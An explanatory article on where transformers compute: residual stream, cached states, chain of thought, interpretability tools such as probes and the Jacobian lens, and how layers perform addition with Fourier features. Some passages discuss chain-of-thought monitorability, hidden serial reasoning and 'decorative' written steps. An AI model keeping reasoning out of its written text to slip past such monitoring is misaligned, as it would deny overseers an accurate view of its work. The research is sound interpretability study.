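# Do language models reason between tokens? What interpretability shows about computation inside transformer layers

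## How a language model produces text, and where it can compute

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict text. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes one token at a time. Before each token appears, a stack of layers performs a large numerical calculation that readers don't see. Nearly all leading models share the same basic design, the transformer.

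Many current models also write out intermediate steps before they answer a hard question. Some people think a model reasons only through the text it writes, while others think the reasoning happens in the layers and the text is a partial report of it. Much of this dispute depends on which parts of a transformer can pass information to which other parts.

### From one token to the next

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) introduces the transformer with the example "So long and thanks". Suppose each word is one token and the model has to produce the token after "thanks".

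The model first looks up "thanks" in a table that holds one vector, a list of numbers, for every token in its vocabulary. This vector is the token's embedding, and the model combines it with information about the token's position in the sequence. The vector had 512 entries in the original transformer and has thousands in large models today.

From here on, the model keeps one vector at each token position, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back. After any layer, the stream is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers so far have added. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it.

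According to Jurafsky and Martin, a model stacks from 12 to 96 or more layers in this way, and each layer has two parts. The first part, attention, copies information from earlier positions to the current one. The layer computes a vector called a query from the stream at the current position, and a key and a value from the stream at each position up to and including the current one. Each position's score is the dot product of the query and that position's key, divided by the square root of the number of entries in the key. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The layer then takes the weighted sum of the values, multiplies it by another matrix, and adds the result to the stream. Each layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel.

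Jurafsky and Martin illustrate attention with the sentence opening "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". At the token "it", the largest attention weights can fall on "chicken" and "road", since "it" might refer to either. This brings information about both nouns to the position where the model needs it.

The other part, the feed-forward layer (also called an MLP), processes the vector at each position without access to the others. In the original design, it expands the vector's 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero, and compresses the result back to 512. Its weights are the same at every position but differ from layer to layer.

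After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by an unembedding matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the stream holds little more than the identity of the current token at the first layer, but by the last layer the prediction of the next token can be read directly from it.

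One such run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces probabilities for the next token. The program that runs the model then picks a token according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, and appends it to the text. If it picks "for", the cycle starts again with "for" as the newest token. Lecture slides from Stanford (2025) show the loop two words later, when the text is "So long and thanks for all", every word in the vocabulary has a probability, and the program picks "the".

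### Cached states, and which layers can read them

To predict the token after "thanks", the model needs information about "So", "long" and "and". A naive program would get it by running the whole text through the model again for every new token. Sebastian Raschka, who writes technical books on language models, uses this repeated work to explain why programs normally store the keys and values from earlier positions and reuse them. These cached states are often called the KV cache. In a basic implementation, Raschka explains, each attention block has its own cache, which grows with the text.

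Caching saves work without changing the calculation, because each position in these models can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Nothing the model computed at "long" depended on "and" or "thanks", so a second run would give the same numbers. Later positions can read the states at earlier positions but cannot change them. A reader's comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out that extra tokens placed after a maths problem therefore give the model more positions at which to work on it. The pass that produces the answer can read the results through those tokens' keys and values. Placing the same tokens before the problem would not help in this way, because the computation at their positions could not use the problem.

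The most important restriction is that only layers above layer k can read, at later positions, what layer k adds to the stream. When layer 5 attends to an earlier position, it uses keys and values that layer 5 computed there from the stream it received, which contained the work of layers 1 to 4 and nothing higher. In *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*, Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020) pointed out that this is odd during text generation, because the higher-level states of earlier positions already exist but the lower layers at the new position cannot access them.

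Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, write the rule as a set. When the model computes layer ℓ at position t, the earlier states within reach are

{(t′, ℓ′) : t′ < t, ℓ′ < ℓ}

where t′ is an earlier position and ℓ′ a lower layer. They call unwritten computation "depth-frozen": it survives in the cache, but only at the height where the model produced it or above. The output of the top layer does not even get that far. No layer above it exists to make keys and values from it, so its only use is to score the next token.

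The sampled token does return to the first layer, but it carries little information. A choice among |V| possible tokens conveys at most log₂|V| bits. The example model in Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah's *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so each sampled token can carry a little over 17 bits, while the vector at each position, including the one the token is sampled from, has 2,048 entries. Suppose the final vector gave "for" a probability of 55 per cent and "you" 40 per cent. If the program samples "for", the next pass starts from the embedding of "for", which is the same however close the choice was. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) likewise notes that the final state preserves more about the range of likely continuations than the single token drawn from it.

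Designers accept the restriction because it makes training fast. In training, the whole text is known in advance and no layer waits for a higher layer at an earlier position, so the computer can process layer 1 at every position at once, then layer 2, and so on. During generation, the model has to produce tokens in order, so the restriction no longer helps, as Wang and colleagues note. They propose removing it by feeding the top-layer vector back into the bottom of the stack.

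### A grid of four positions and three layers

A toy model with three layers is enough to show the permitted routes. Suppose a user typed "So long" and the model then sampled "and" and "thanks". Each cell in the grid stands for what one layer computes at one position.

| | "So" | "long" | "and" | "thanks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 | A3 | B3 | C3 | D3 |
| Layer 2 | A2 | B2 | C2 | D2 |
| Layer 1 | A1 | B1 | C1 | D1 |

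B1 is the computation that layer 1 does at "long". B2 and B3, directly above it, can use its result, and so can C2, C3, D2 and D3, which are higher up and to the right. C1 and D1 cannot, because they are in the same row as B1.

B2's output goes to fewer cells, namely B3 above it and C3 and D3 to its right. B3's output goes to none. B3 affects later computation only through the token that the program samples from it, "and", which enters the grid underneath C1. If the model computed something at B3 that would be useful at C1 or D1, either the word "and" has to convey it or the later layers have to compute it again. A3 also produces a prediction, but the user had already supplied "long", so the program ignores that prediction and A3 affects nothing.

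Every move to the right through attention also climbs at least one row, so a hidden route can pass through at most three cells, whether it stays in one column (D1, D2, D3) or crosses several (A1, B2, C3). A route through the text can return to the bottom row and climb again. For example, it can climb from B1 to B3, pass through the word "and" to C1, climb to C3, pass through "thanks" to D1, and climb to D3, for a total of nine cells.

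Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe such routes as moves "up", "right" and "down". In a standard transformer, information can move down, from later layers to earlier ones, only through a token that the model writes. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. The longest chain of hidden steps therefore grows with the number of layers, as Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) also observe in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. This puts some limit on what a model can work out before it has to write.

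### Three places where work can happen

A language model can compute in three ways: from layer to layer at one position, across positions through cached states, and through the text it writes.

Within a single column, each layer can build on the results of earlier layers. Before the model produces the next token, layer 1 over "thanks" might retrieve a fact, layer 2 might combine it with another, and layer 3 might turn the result into a prediction.

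The model can use results from earlier positions because the cache stores them. For example, layer 3 can read a result that layer 2 computed three tokens earlier, and the words written in between may have nothing to do with that result. Attention can draw on vectors from every earlier position, so many positions can each contribute a piece. However, a result doesn't pass through any more layers while it is in the cache. Even after a thousand tokens, it is still at the layer where the model computed it.

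A model can return a result from its later layers to layer 1 by writing it as text. Every layer can then process those words, but the result has to be expressed in tokens.

These three routes carry information, and the same layers do the computing in each. A real forward pass combines them, because the column over "thanks" starts from a written token, passes information up through the layers, and uses cached states at each one.

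The phrase "between tokens" can mean either of the hidden routes. In the narrow sense, it means computation up the layers, within the single forward pass that separates one token from the next. People also use it for a longer hidden computation across positions, which continues while the model produces several tokens and shows up in the text later. Showing that a model can combine two facts inside one forward pass does not show that it can carry a hidden line of reasoning through a paragraph. A failure to find the longer computation would not be evidence against the shorter kind either.

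### Chain of thought and reasoning models

A chain of thought is the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer. Raschka gives the example of asking a model for two numbers whose sum is 10 and whose product is 21. The model first writes 5 and 5, which have the right sum but a product of 25. It then writes 3 and 7, checks both conditions, and answers. The program produces this text as it does any other, running one forward pass and sampling one token at a time. Korbak and colleagues compare a chain of thought to working memory, where the model can store an intermediate result and use it in later processing.

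An ordinary model will often write such steps if a user asks for them. A reasoning model is one trained to write them at length before it answers or acts. The training generally uses reinforcement learning, in which developers reward correct final answers. In the usual form of this training, as Korbak and colleagues describe it, nobody grades the intermediate text directly, so training changes that text only to the extent that it helps produce a rewarded answer.

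Developers do not always show this text to users. According to Raschka, OpenAI has hidden most of it since o1, its first reasoning model. A token counts as written rather than hidden computation once the program has sampled it and fed it back to the model, whether or not the user can see it. The developer can read it in either case.

Writing a chain of thought also adds computation that does not appear in the text. The model runs each token through all of its layers, producing keys and values that later positions can attend to. If a model writes 500 tokens before its answer, the answer can draw on both the text and the computation in the layers at those 500 positions. A reader cannot tell from the text alone how much each contributed.

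## What "models reason only in text" could mean, and what would test it

The claim that models reason only in text can mean at least three things: that all the reasoning is in the text, that long reasoning has to go through the text, or that the text accurately describes how the model reached its answer. Evidence against one of these may not be evidence against the other two.

### Exclusivity, necessity and accuracy

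The exclusivity claim is that every reasoning step a model takes is a step in its written text. On this view, the layers turn one piece of text into the next but do no reasoning of their own. Wang (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought*, argues against a similar hypothesis, in which a model needs hidden states to generate the words but multi-step reasoning works primarily through the words themselves. This hypothesis is weaker than the exclusivity claim because "primarily" leaves room for some hidden reasoning steps, while a single such step would refute the exclusivity claim.

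The necessity claim is that sufficiently long reasoning has to pass through written text. It allows for hidden steps but holds that a model can chain together only a limited number of them. The argument for it rests on the fixed number of layers, a limit that Brown-Cohen and colleagues turned into a measure called opaque serial depth. The claim also has experimental support. Emmons and colleagues (2025) found that a chain of thought is likely to matter more to the answer on harder tasks, as *Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) points out.

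The accuracy claim is that the written text reports the steps that produced the answer. Kang and colleagues test this claim without endorsing it. They write that in a trustworthy explanation, each step both helps produce the next and gives a reason to believe it. But a written step can justify an answer without having helped produce it. For example, someone who has to show their working for 4 + 7 may recall 11 from memory and only then write out the steps.

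Each claim can hold where another fails. Necessity holds but exclusivity fails for a model that can add two small numbers in its layers but has to write down running totals to add fifty of them. The reverse would be true of a model that could do the whole sum in its layers but, after training on worked solutions, writes out every step and relies on what it wrote.

Accuracy is independent of both exclusivity and necessity. If a model works out 21 in its layers, writes "21" and continues from there, the text reports the step correctly even though the step happened before the word appeared. A model could also take all its real steps in text but surround them with steps that do nothing. The exclusivity claim would then hold, but the text would give a false picture of how the model got its answer. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) proposes finding such steps by slightly shifting the numbers in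 the reasoning text and checking whether the model's answer changes. It classifies steps that the answer depends on as "true thinking" and steps with minimal effect as "decorative". Necessity can also hold without accuracy, since the text a model needs for a long calculation may leave out a hint that decided the result.

The claims therefore need different evidence. One well-confirmed hidden step would refute exclusivity, but it wouldn't test necessity, which concerns how long a hidden chain can get. To judge accuracy, researchers have to compare the text with the process that produced the answer, and the result may differ from one problem to the next.

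Better performance with a chain of thought doesn't show that models reason only in text. Wang points out that the extra computation that comes with more text might explain the gain, whatever the words say. To attribute the gain to the words, an experimenter would have to hold the amount of computation fixed and change the meaning of a written step. The answer should then change to match, and extra computation without that meaning should not bring the same benefit. The answer also should not be fixed in the hidden states before the relevant words appear. According to Wang, most existing experiments don't meet this standard. The claim that models reason only in text is best supported in systems that enforce it, such as those where a separate program computes the answer from the model's written steps.

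### What counts as a reasoning step

To test any of these claims, researchers need a definition of a reasoning step that applies to both layers and text. Under a workable definition, an intermediate result is a reasoning step if the model represents it, computes it before the answer, and gives a different answer when researchers change it.

A model should complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The intermediate result is "spider", a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer. To show that "spider" is a hidden step, researchers have to find it in the model's internal state and show that it arises at a lower layer, or an earlier position, than "8" does. They also have to replace it and get the answer that fits the replacement. If they replace "spider" with "ant", the answer should become "6". An answer of "3", or gibberish, might only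 mean that they had damaged the model.

*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article by a member of the Hugging Face community, sets a similar standard for claims about internal representations. It requires a way to identify the representation, evidence that it has a causal role, and evidence that the model uses it across different contexts. The last requirement is too strict for defining a step, because a result that a model uses for only one question can still be a step towards the answer.

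Under this definition, a program that stores the whole spider sentence together with the answer 8 takes no reasoning step, even though its answer is correct, because nothing in it stands for "spider". A model that had memorised the sentence could behave the same way. A program with two tables, one that leads from "spins webs" to "spider" and another that leads from "spider" and "legs" to 8, does take a reasoning step. A model that writes "the animal is a spider, and spiders have eight legs" may be doing the same two lookups, and most people would call that text a chain of reasoning. Anyone who objects that two lookups in a row are still only memory has to apply the same standard to the written version.

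Recalling a single fact does not pass the test, even when it takes several layers. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which an outside researcher wrote at Anthropic's request, describes how a model completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At the token "Jordan", the model combines the two names and retrieves many facts about him, such as basketball and Chicago, before the text shows which one is needed. At "of", it picks out the sport. "Basketball" is the answer itself, and "Chicago" has no effect on the answer. Unless there is some other unstated result between the prompt and the answer, this example contains no reasoning step.

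A model can also represent a result that it does not use for the task. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives an example with a Spanish passage that never names its language. Using a tool called the Jacobian lens, the researchers could read the word "Spanish" inside the model both when it had to continue the passage and when it had to name a famous author who wrote in that language. When they replaced this representation with the one for "French", the author changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. The readable result was therefore a step in naming the author but not in continuing the passage. The model must have used some information about the language to write Spanish, so the experiment rules out only the representation the researchers changed as a step in that task.

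### Tools for reading a model's state

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read information from a model's activations. To look for "spider", researchers could collect the vectors at one layer for many prompts that imply different animals, label each vector with its animal, and train the probe to predict the label. A linear probe has the form

ŷ = g(Wh + b)

where h is the activation, W and b are numbers learned in training, and g turns the result into a prediction. If the probe is accurate on new prompts, the information is there to read. However, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability methods, warn that later layers may never use it.

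A probe that is too powerful can also produce the result it was meant to find. It might work out "spider" from traces of the words "spins webs", so that the reasoning happens in the probe and not in the model. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed training the same kind of probe on random labels. If accuracy is nearly as high on these as on the real labels, the probe's success is weak evidence about the model. Low accuracy doesn't prove that the information is absent, because it can be present in a form that a simple probe misses. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites a nonlinear probe that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences better than comparable linear ones.

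The logit lens needs no training. It applies the model's own unembedding matrix W_U to the residual stream at a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers. *J-Space* tested this on a 34-layer version of Google's Gemma 3 with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The words "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26, and "eight" appeared at layer 29.

The logit lens assumes that a middle layer stores "spider" in the same direction as the last layer does. Early layers often use different directions, which makes the readout unreliable. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports that the method fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

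The tuned lens tries to fix this with a correction for each layer:

W_U(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the stream at layer ℓ, and researchers train the matrix A_ℓ and the offset b_ℓ to make the readout match the model's final output as closely as possible. As a result, the tuned lens tends to leave out intermediate results and can show an answer that the model has yet to compute. Suppose the stream at some layer contains "spider" and "number of legs", but the model has not yet computed 8. The final output will be "8", so a correction that turns those two concepts into "8" scores better in training than one that displays "spider". For this reason, *Verbalizable Representations* rates the tuned lens below even the plain logit lens for inspecting hidden computation.

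### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses cause and effect in place of correlation. Suppose someone adds a tiny nudge to the stream at layer ℓ and position t. The nudge travels through the remaining layers and shifts the final vector at position t and at later positions. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives that records how far each number in the final vector moves for a small change in each number at layer ℓ. The J-lens takes the average of these matrices:

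J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

The symbol E stands for an average over positions t, over positions t′ at or after t, and over a collection of prompts. *Verbalizable Representations*, which introduced the method, used 1,000 prompts of varied text. To read an activation, researchers multiply it by J_ℓ and then apply the model's normal final steps:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

where "norm" is the model's usual rescaling of the vector. The result is a ranked list of tokens that the activation makes the model more likely to write, now or later. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, the formula gives the logit lens.

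Averaging over many prompts helps keep the J-lens from skipping ahead from "spider" to "8". A nudge towards "spider" can make "spider" more likely in many texts, but it makes "8" more likely only in the few about the number of legs. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* adds that the nudge is too small to set off the further processing that would turn "spider" into "8". In the Gemma example, the J-lens showed "spiders" at layer 21 and ranked it first from layer 22 to layer 24, then shifted to "legs" and "claws". The J-lens showed the animal earlier than the logit lens did, though the comparison covers only one prompt.

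The J-lens also has limits. Each direction corresponds to one token, so the lens handles a concept such as "photoperiodism" badly if the model splits that word into several tokens. Barez and colleagues report that in Claude Sonnet 4.5 the readouts are most informative between about 38 and 92 per cent of the way through the layers. Earlier readouts are noisy, and later ones mostly show the coming output. The formula also replaces all the later layers with one linear map. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses this map as the best linear approximation close to a given activation, and shows that it is biased when applied more widely.

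### Tools for changing a model's state

Reading tools can show that a result is present and roughly where it first appears, but researchers have to change the result to find out whether the answer depends on it.

One way is to delete what a probe reads. If w is the probe's direction, amnesic probing removes that direction from the activation:

h̃ = h − (hᵀw / ‖w‖²) w

If the answer gets worse, the model probably used the deleted information, although the deletion may also have removed something else. If the answer stays the same, the model may have a second copy of the information elsewhere.

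Activation patching replaces information instead of deleting it. Researchers run the model on a sentence that implies an ant, save its state at one layer and position, and paste that state into a run on the spider sentence. If the answer changes from 8 to 6, the pasted state contained something the model uses. But that state is a whole vector, which contains many things. If the model had already computed 6 in the ant run, the patch may have copied that answer instead of a representation of the animal.

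The J-lens allows a narrower patch, the coordinate swap. Every token has its own J-lens vector, which is that token's row in the matrix W_U J_ℓ. To swap "spider" for "ant", researchers put the two vectors side by side in a matrix V and compute

c = V⁺h

h_patched = h + V(σ(c) − c)

The first line finds the activation's two coordinates, the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in it. V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, needed because the two vectors may overlap. σ swaps the two coordinates. If they were 3.0 for "spider" and 0.2 for "ant", the swap would subtract 2.8 times the spider vector and add 2.8 times the ant vector. Any part of the activation at right angles to both vectors stays the same. When the Anthropic researchers did this at every token position of the spider sentence, Claude Sonnet 4.5's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

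A swap depends more on the quality of the J-lens directions than a readout does. According to *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, an imperfect direction removes only part of a concept, and stronger interventions add more of the direction's error to the activation. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) offers some evidence from Minerva-7B, a smaller model. When the researchers erased the J-lens direction of a false answer, the model corrected itself in 11 cases. It never did so in control runs, such as those where they erased a random direction. But erasing the false answer's direction also made the response worse in 3 of the 25 cases evaluated. The researchers concluded that the method is mainly useful for reading, and they called their automatic scoring of the corrections unreliable.

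An attribution graph is meant to show the whole route a model takes to an answer on one prompt. Researchers first train a simplified copy of the model, in which a large set of features replaces the feed-forward layers. Only a few features are active at a time, and many have a recognisable meaning. For a given prompt, they then calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. A graph of the spider sentence might have an arrow from "spins webs" to "spider" and another from "spider" to "8". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. A graph describes the simplified copy, which may reach the same output by a different route from the original. The graph becomes good evidence about the original model once someone changes the same features in that model and gets the effect the graph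 predicts.

### How a convincing result can mislead

The most common mistake is to assume that a model uses whatever information can be read from its activations. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that reads whether a statement is true. They gave Gemma 2 9B factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and split its activations into 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely each matched the probe's direction, and again by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to each. The two top-16 lists shared only two features. Deleting features that ranked high in both rankings flipped the answer for 13 to 27 per cent of statements, depending on how many features were deleted. Deleting features that ranked high only in the probe's ranking flipped 6 per cent, and deleting random ones flipped 1 per cent. When the researchers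 built the rankings on half of the data and tested them on the rest, the gap between the first two groups narrowed to 12 against 8.5 per cent. This is one small study of one model, so the exact numbers matter less than the poor match between the lists.

A model can also use information that a probe mostly fails to recover. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could read the count at the objects' positions, but patching those positions did not change the prediction. In the middle layers, patching them changed the prediction, even though the probe recovered little about the count. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a hidden step is missing.

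A swap can also change the answer without showing that the model reasoned in steps. The direction for "spider" might contain some of the direction for "8", since the two often occur together. Swapping "spider" for "ant" would then also add some of the direction for "6", and the answer would change even if the model never worked out the number of legs from the animal. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* describes a related possibility for "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". The model might add a general "Frenchness" to a signal for "capital city" and get "Paris" without finding "France" first.

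The Anthropic researchers checked for this by swapping either the intermediate result or the answer at different depths. If the intermediate swap worked only because it contained part of the answer, both swaps should take effect in the same layers. But the intermediate swap took effect earlier, by a median of about 17 per cent. This supports the order that the definition of a step requires, and the reviewer found it persuasive. However, when the reviewer's team repeated the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, the two swaps were about equally effective on some prompts. So the check may hold on average but fail for a particular question.

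The hardest problem is that an intervention can change the mechanism it is supposed to measure. Kang and colleagues found this in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, when it added three-digit numbers. A typical chain of thought contains "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541". The researchers changed the second 511 to 611 and checked whether the model then wrote 641, which follows from the altered text, or 541, which is correct. Averaged across the steps they tested, the model followed the altered text only 39.3 per cent of the time. On its face, this suggests that the model often doesn't depend on its written steps.

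In further experiments, the researchers changed the number inside the model. The model usually followed the altered number when they made the change at layers 5 to 19, but mostly kept the original result when they made it at earlier or later layers. They therefore suggest another explanation, that the early layers detect the inconsistency and the model then draws its information from elsewhere.

To test this, they recorded attention patterns from unaltered runs and forced the model to use them on the altered text. For one of the addition steps, the model then followed the altered number 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 21.1 per cent when its attention was free to adjust. With patterns from other altered runs, the figure was 14.7 per cent, so fixing the attention does not by itself explain the rise. The first experiment therefore probably understated how much this written step matters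 in normal use. But forcing the attention also departs from normal use, because it prevents the model from reacting to the error.

The same difficulty affects experiments on hidden steps. Kang and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers disabled one part of a model and other parts took over, which can make a component the model normally relies on look unimportant. They also cite Makelov and colleagues (2024), who showed that a patch can activate a normally dormant pathway and so make an unused representation look important. Three-digit addition may be especially prone to such effects, since the model may be able to get the sum without its written steps. Harder problems may leave fewer alternative routes to the answer, but Kang and colleagues suspect that the effect persists because each step of a hard problem is still easy.

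## How layers do arithmetic

When a model answers "36 + 59 =" directly with "95", any calculation happens inside its layers. Addition is useful for studying these hidden steps because each problem has a known answer, and researchers can change one digit and observe the effect. The main alternative explanation is that the model memorized many of the answers during training, since there are only 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. The evidence mostly points to calculation, though by methods that schools don't teach.

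### Adding on a circle

The earliest clear account came from studies of small transformers trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. Six hours after 8 o'clock is 2 o'clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 modulo 12. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, trace the idea to Liu and colleagues (2022), who found that one-layer transformers generalise on this task when they learn to represent numbers as points on a circle. Nanda and colleagues (2023) explained how such a network adds two points, and Zhong and colleagues (2023) named the method the Clock algorithm.

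On a circle with p equally spaced positions, the number a sits at the angle θ_a = 2πa/p. The network stores this position as two coordinates, cos θ_a and sin θ_a. Adding b means rotating the point by a further θ_b, but the network has no angles to add, only cosines and sines. The angle-addition formulas give the coordinates of the result:

cos(θ_a + θ_b) = cos θ_a cos θ_b − sin θ_a sin θ_b

sin(θ_a + θ_b) = sin θ_a cos θ_b + cos θ_a sin θ_b

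To find the last digit of 6 + 9, take a circle with ten positions, 36 degrees apart. The digit 6 sits at 216 degrees, where the cosine is −0.81 and the sine is −0.59. The digit 9 sits at 324 degrees, where the cosine is 0.81 and the sine is −0.59. The formulas then give

cosine: (−0.81)(0.81) − (−0.59)(−0.59) ≈ −1

sine: (−0.59)(0.81) + (−0.81)(−0.59) = 0

A cosine of −1 and a sine of 0 put the result at 180 degrees, the position of 5. The full sum is 15, but 15 and 5 are the same point on this circle, so the network gets the last digit without having to compute the tens digit.

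To turn the point into an answer, the network can score each candidate digit by the cosine of the angle between the digit's position on the circle and the point. The digit 5 scores 1, but its neighbours 4 and 6 score 0.81, only slightly less. A second circle, with one position for even numbers and one for odd, gives 5 a score of 1 and both neighbours −1. Adding the two scores gives 2 for 5 and −0.19 for its neighbours. Several circles therefore distinguish the answer much more clearly than one.

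Each term in the formulas multiplies a function of a by a function of b. A feed-forward layer can't multiply two inputs directly because it starts from weighted sums, but its non-linear step can approximate the product. In principle, a layer that can square numbers can also multiply them, because xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4. Even small networks don't all add in the same way. Zhong and colleagues found that a different method, the Pizza algorithm, better explains how some of them add.

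### Fourier features in pretrained models

A network trained only on modular sums might easily develop circles that a model trained on ordinary text would never need. To test this, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, studied GPT-2-XL, a 48-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019. They trained it further on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260, and held back a tenth of the examples as a test. The model answered 99.74 per cent of the held-back questions correctly, so it could not simply have memorised the answers during the extra training.

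The researchers then applied the logit lens to every layer and found that the answer emerged gradually. Between layers 20 and 30, the readout was seldom exactly right but often within 10 of the answer, and later layers narrowed it down. If the model were looking up a stored answer, they would have expected some layer to produce it in a single step, as earlier work had found for a country and its capital.

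They also measured how much each attention and feed-forward layer added to the score of every number the model could write. For 15 + 93, most layers favoured numbers near 108, the correct answer. Some layers favoured every number that leaves the same remainder as 108 when divided by a particular number. The feed-forward part of layer 33, for example, raised the scores of even numbers.

A Fourier transform makes this pattern easier to see by rewriting the scores as a sum of waves. A wave with a period of 10 can peak at 8, 18, 28 and so on, including 108, while a wave with a period of 520 rises and falls once over the whole range of numbers the model can write as one token. The scores contain only a few strong short waves, with periods of around 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. In the example, the sum of just the five largest waves, both long and short, peaks at 108.

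The model needs both long and short waves. A long wave is almost flat near its peak. If a wave with a period of 520 peaks at 108, its value at 109 is lower by less than one part in ten thousand, and the model would also have trouble placing the peak that precisely. A wave with a period of 2 separates 108 from 109 completely. But waves with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 all repeat every ten steps, so they cannot distinguish 108 from 98 or 118. The long waves only have to be accurate enough to rule out numbers ten away.

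Zhou and colleagues filtered waves out of different parts of the model to see which parts supply which waves. Removing the short waves from the feed-forward layers did no harm, and neither did removing the long waves from attention. They concluded that feed-forward layers mainly approximate the size of the answer, while attention mainly handles remainders. Feed-forward layers do some of the remainder work too, since the layer that picked out even numbers was a feed-forward layer.

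The waves depend on what the model learned from text. The same network, trained on sums from random starting weights, used only the long waves and was less accurate. With the token embeddings of a pretrained model, it reached perfect test accuracy. The number embeddings of many pretrained models had strong waves with periods 2, 5 and 10, and the same mechanism appeared in models with no extra training on sums.

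### The number helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for the same structure in three pretrained models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. They tested the models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, each of which has a single-token answer. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0 per cent.

In GPT-J, part of the vector for each number after the first layer repeated with periods of 2, 5 and 10, as Zhou and colleagues had found. Another part increased roughly in a straight line from 0 to 99. A repeating part can be drawn as a circle, and a circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase. A number's height on the staircase gives its rough size, and its angle around the staircase gives its remainder when divided by the period.

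Their full description has one line and four circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100:

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), …, cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

h_a = C B(a)ᵀ

B(a) contains nine numbers, one for the line and two for each circle, and the matrix C places them in the much longer vector h_a. The number 36 is at position 36 on the line and at 216 degrees on the circle with period 10, the same place as 6, 16 and 26. To represent 36 + 59, a model has to add the two positions on the line and, on each circle, rotate the point for 36 by the angle for 59.

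The researchers used activation patching to test whether the model uses the helix. They ran the model on a sum with the wrong first number, replaced the state at that number with the helix version of the state for the right number, and measured how much the right answer's score rose. They compared this with patching in the real state and with patching in a nine-dimensional summary made from the directions in which the vectors vary most, which assumes nothing about their shape.

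| Task | Real state | Helix | Nine main directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a ÷ 5, whole part only | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| x − a = 0, find x | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

Each figure is the rise in the right answer's score at the layer where the patch worked best. The helix recovers most of the effect for addition and subtraction, where it outperforms the general summary. It does worse than the summary on the other three tasks, so the vectors must contain something useful that the helix leaves out. A control helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no causal effect. Removing the helix directions from the model hurt addition about as much as removing the whole state at that position.

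### Where the two numbers meet

At the token "36" in "36 + 59 =", the model can't yet use 59, so a later position has to combine the two numbers. In 2023, Stolfo and colleagues identified the parts of language models involved in addition, according to Kantamneni and Tegmark, who studied what those parts do to the numbers and worked this out in most detail for GPT-J.

GPT-J has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. Each number's helix first forms at that number's own token. Much of this happens in layer 0, since the helix fits much better after that layer than before it. A small set of attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, then copies both helices to the last token. There, the feed-forward parts of layers 14 to 18 combine them into a new helix for a + b, and the feed-forward parts of layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into scores for the possible answers.

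The evidence for the new helix comes from patching the last token. At some layers, a helix fitted to a + b with nine numbers reproduced the state's effect better than a general summary with 27. Few of the attention heads matter much, since patching 17 of the 448 had 80 per cent of the effect of patching them all. The researchers also found the helix for the sum in the other two models and took this as strong evidence that all three use the Clock algorithm, but they traced the individual parts only in GPT-J.

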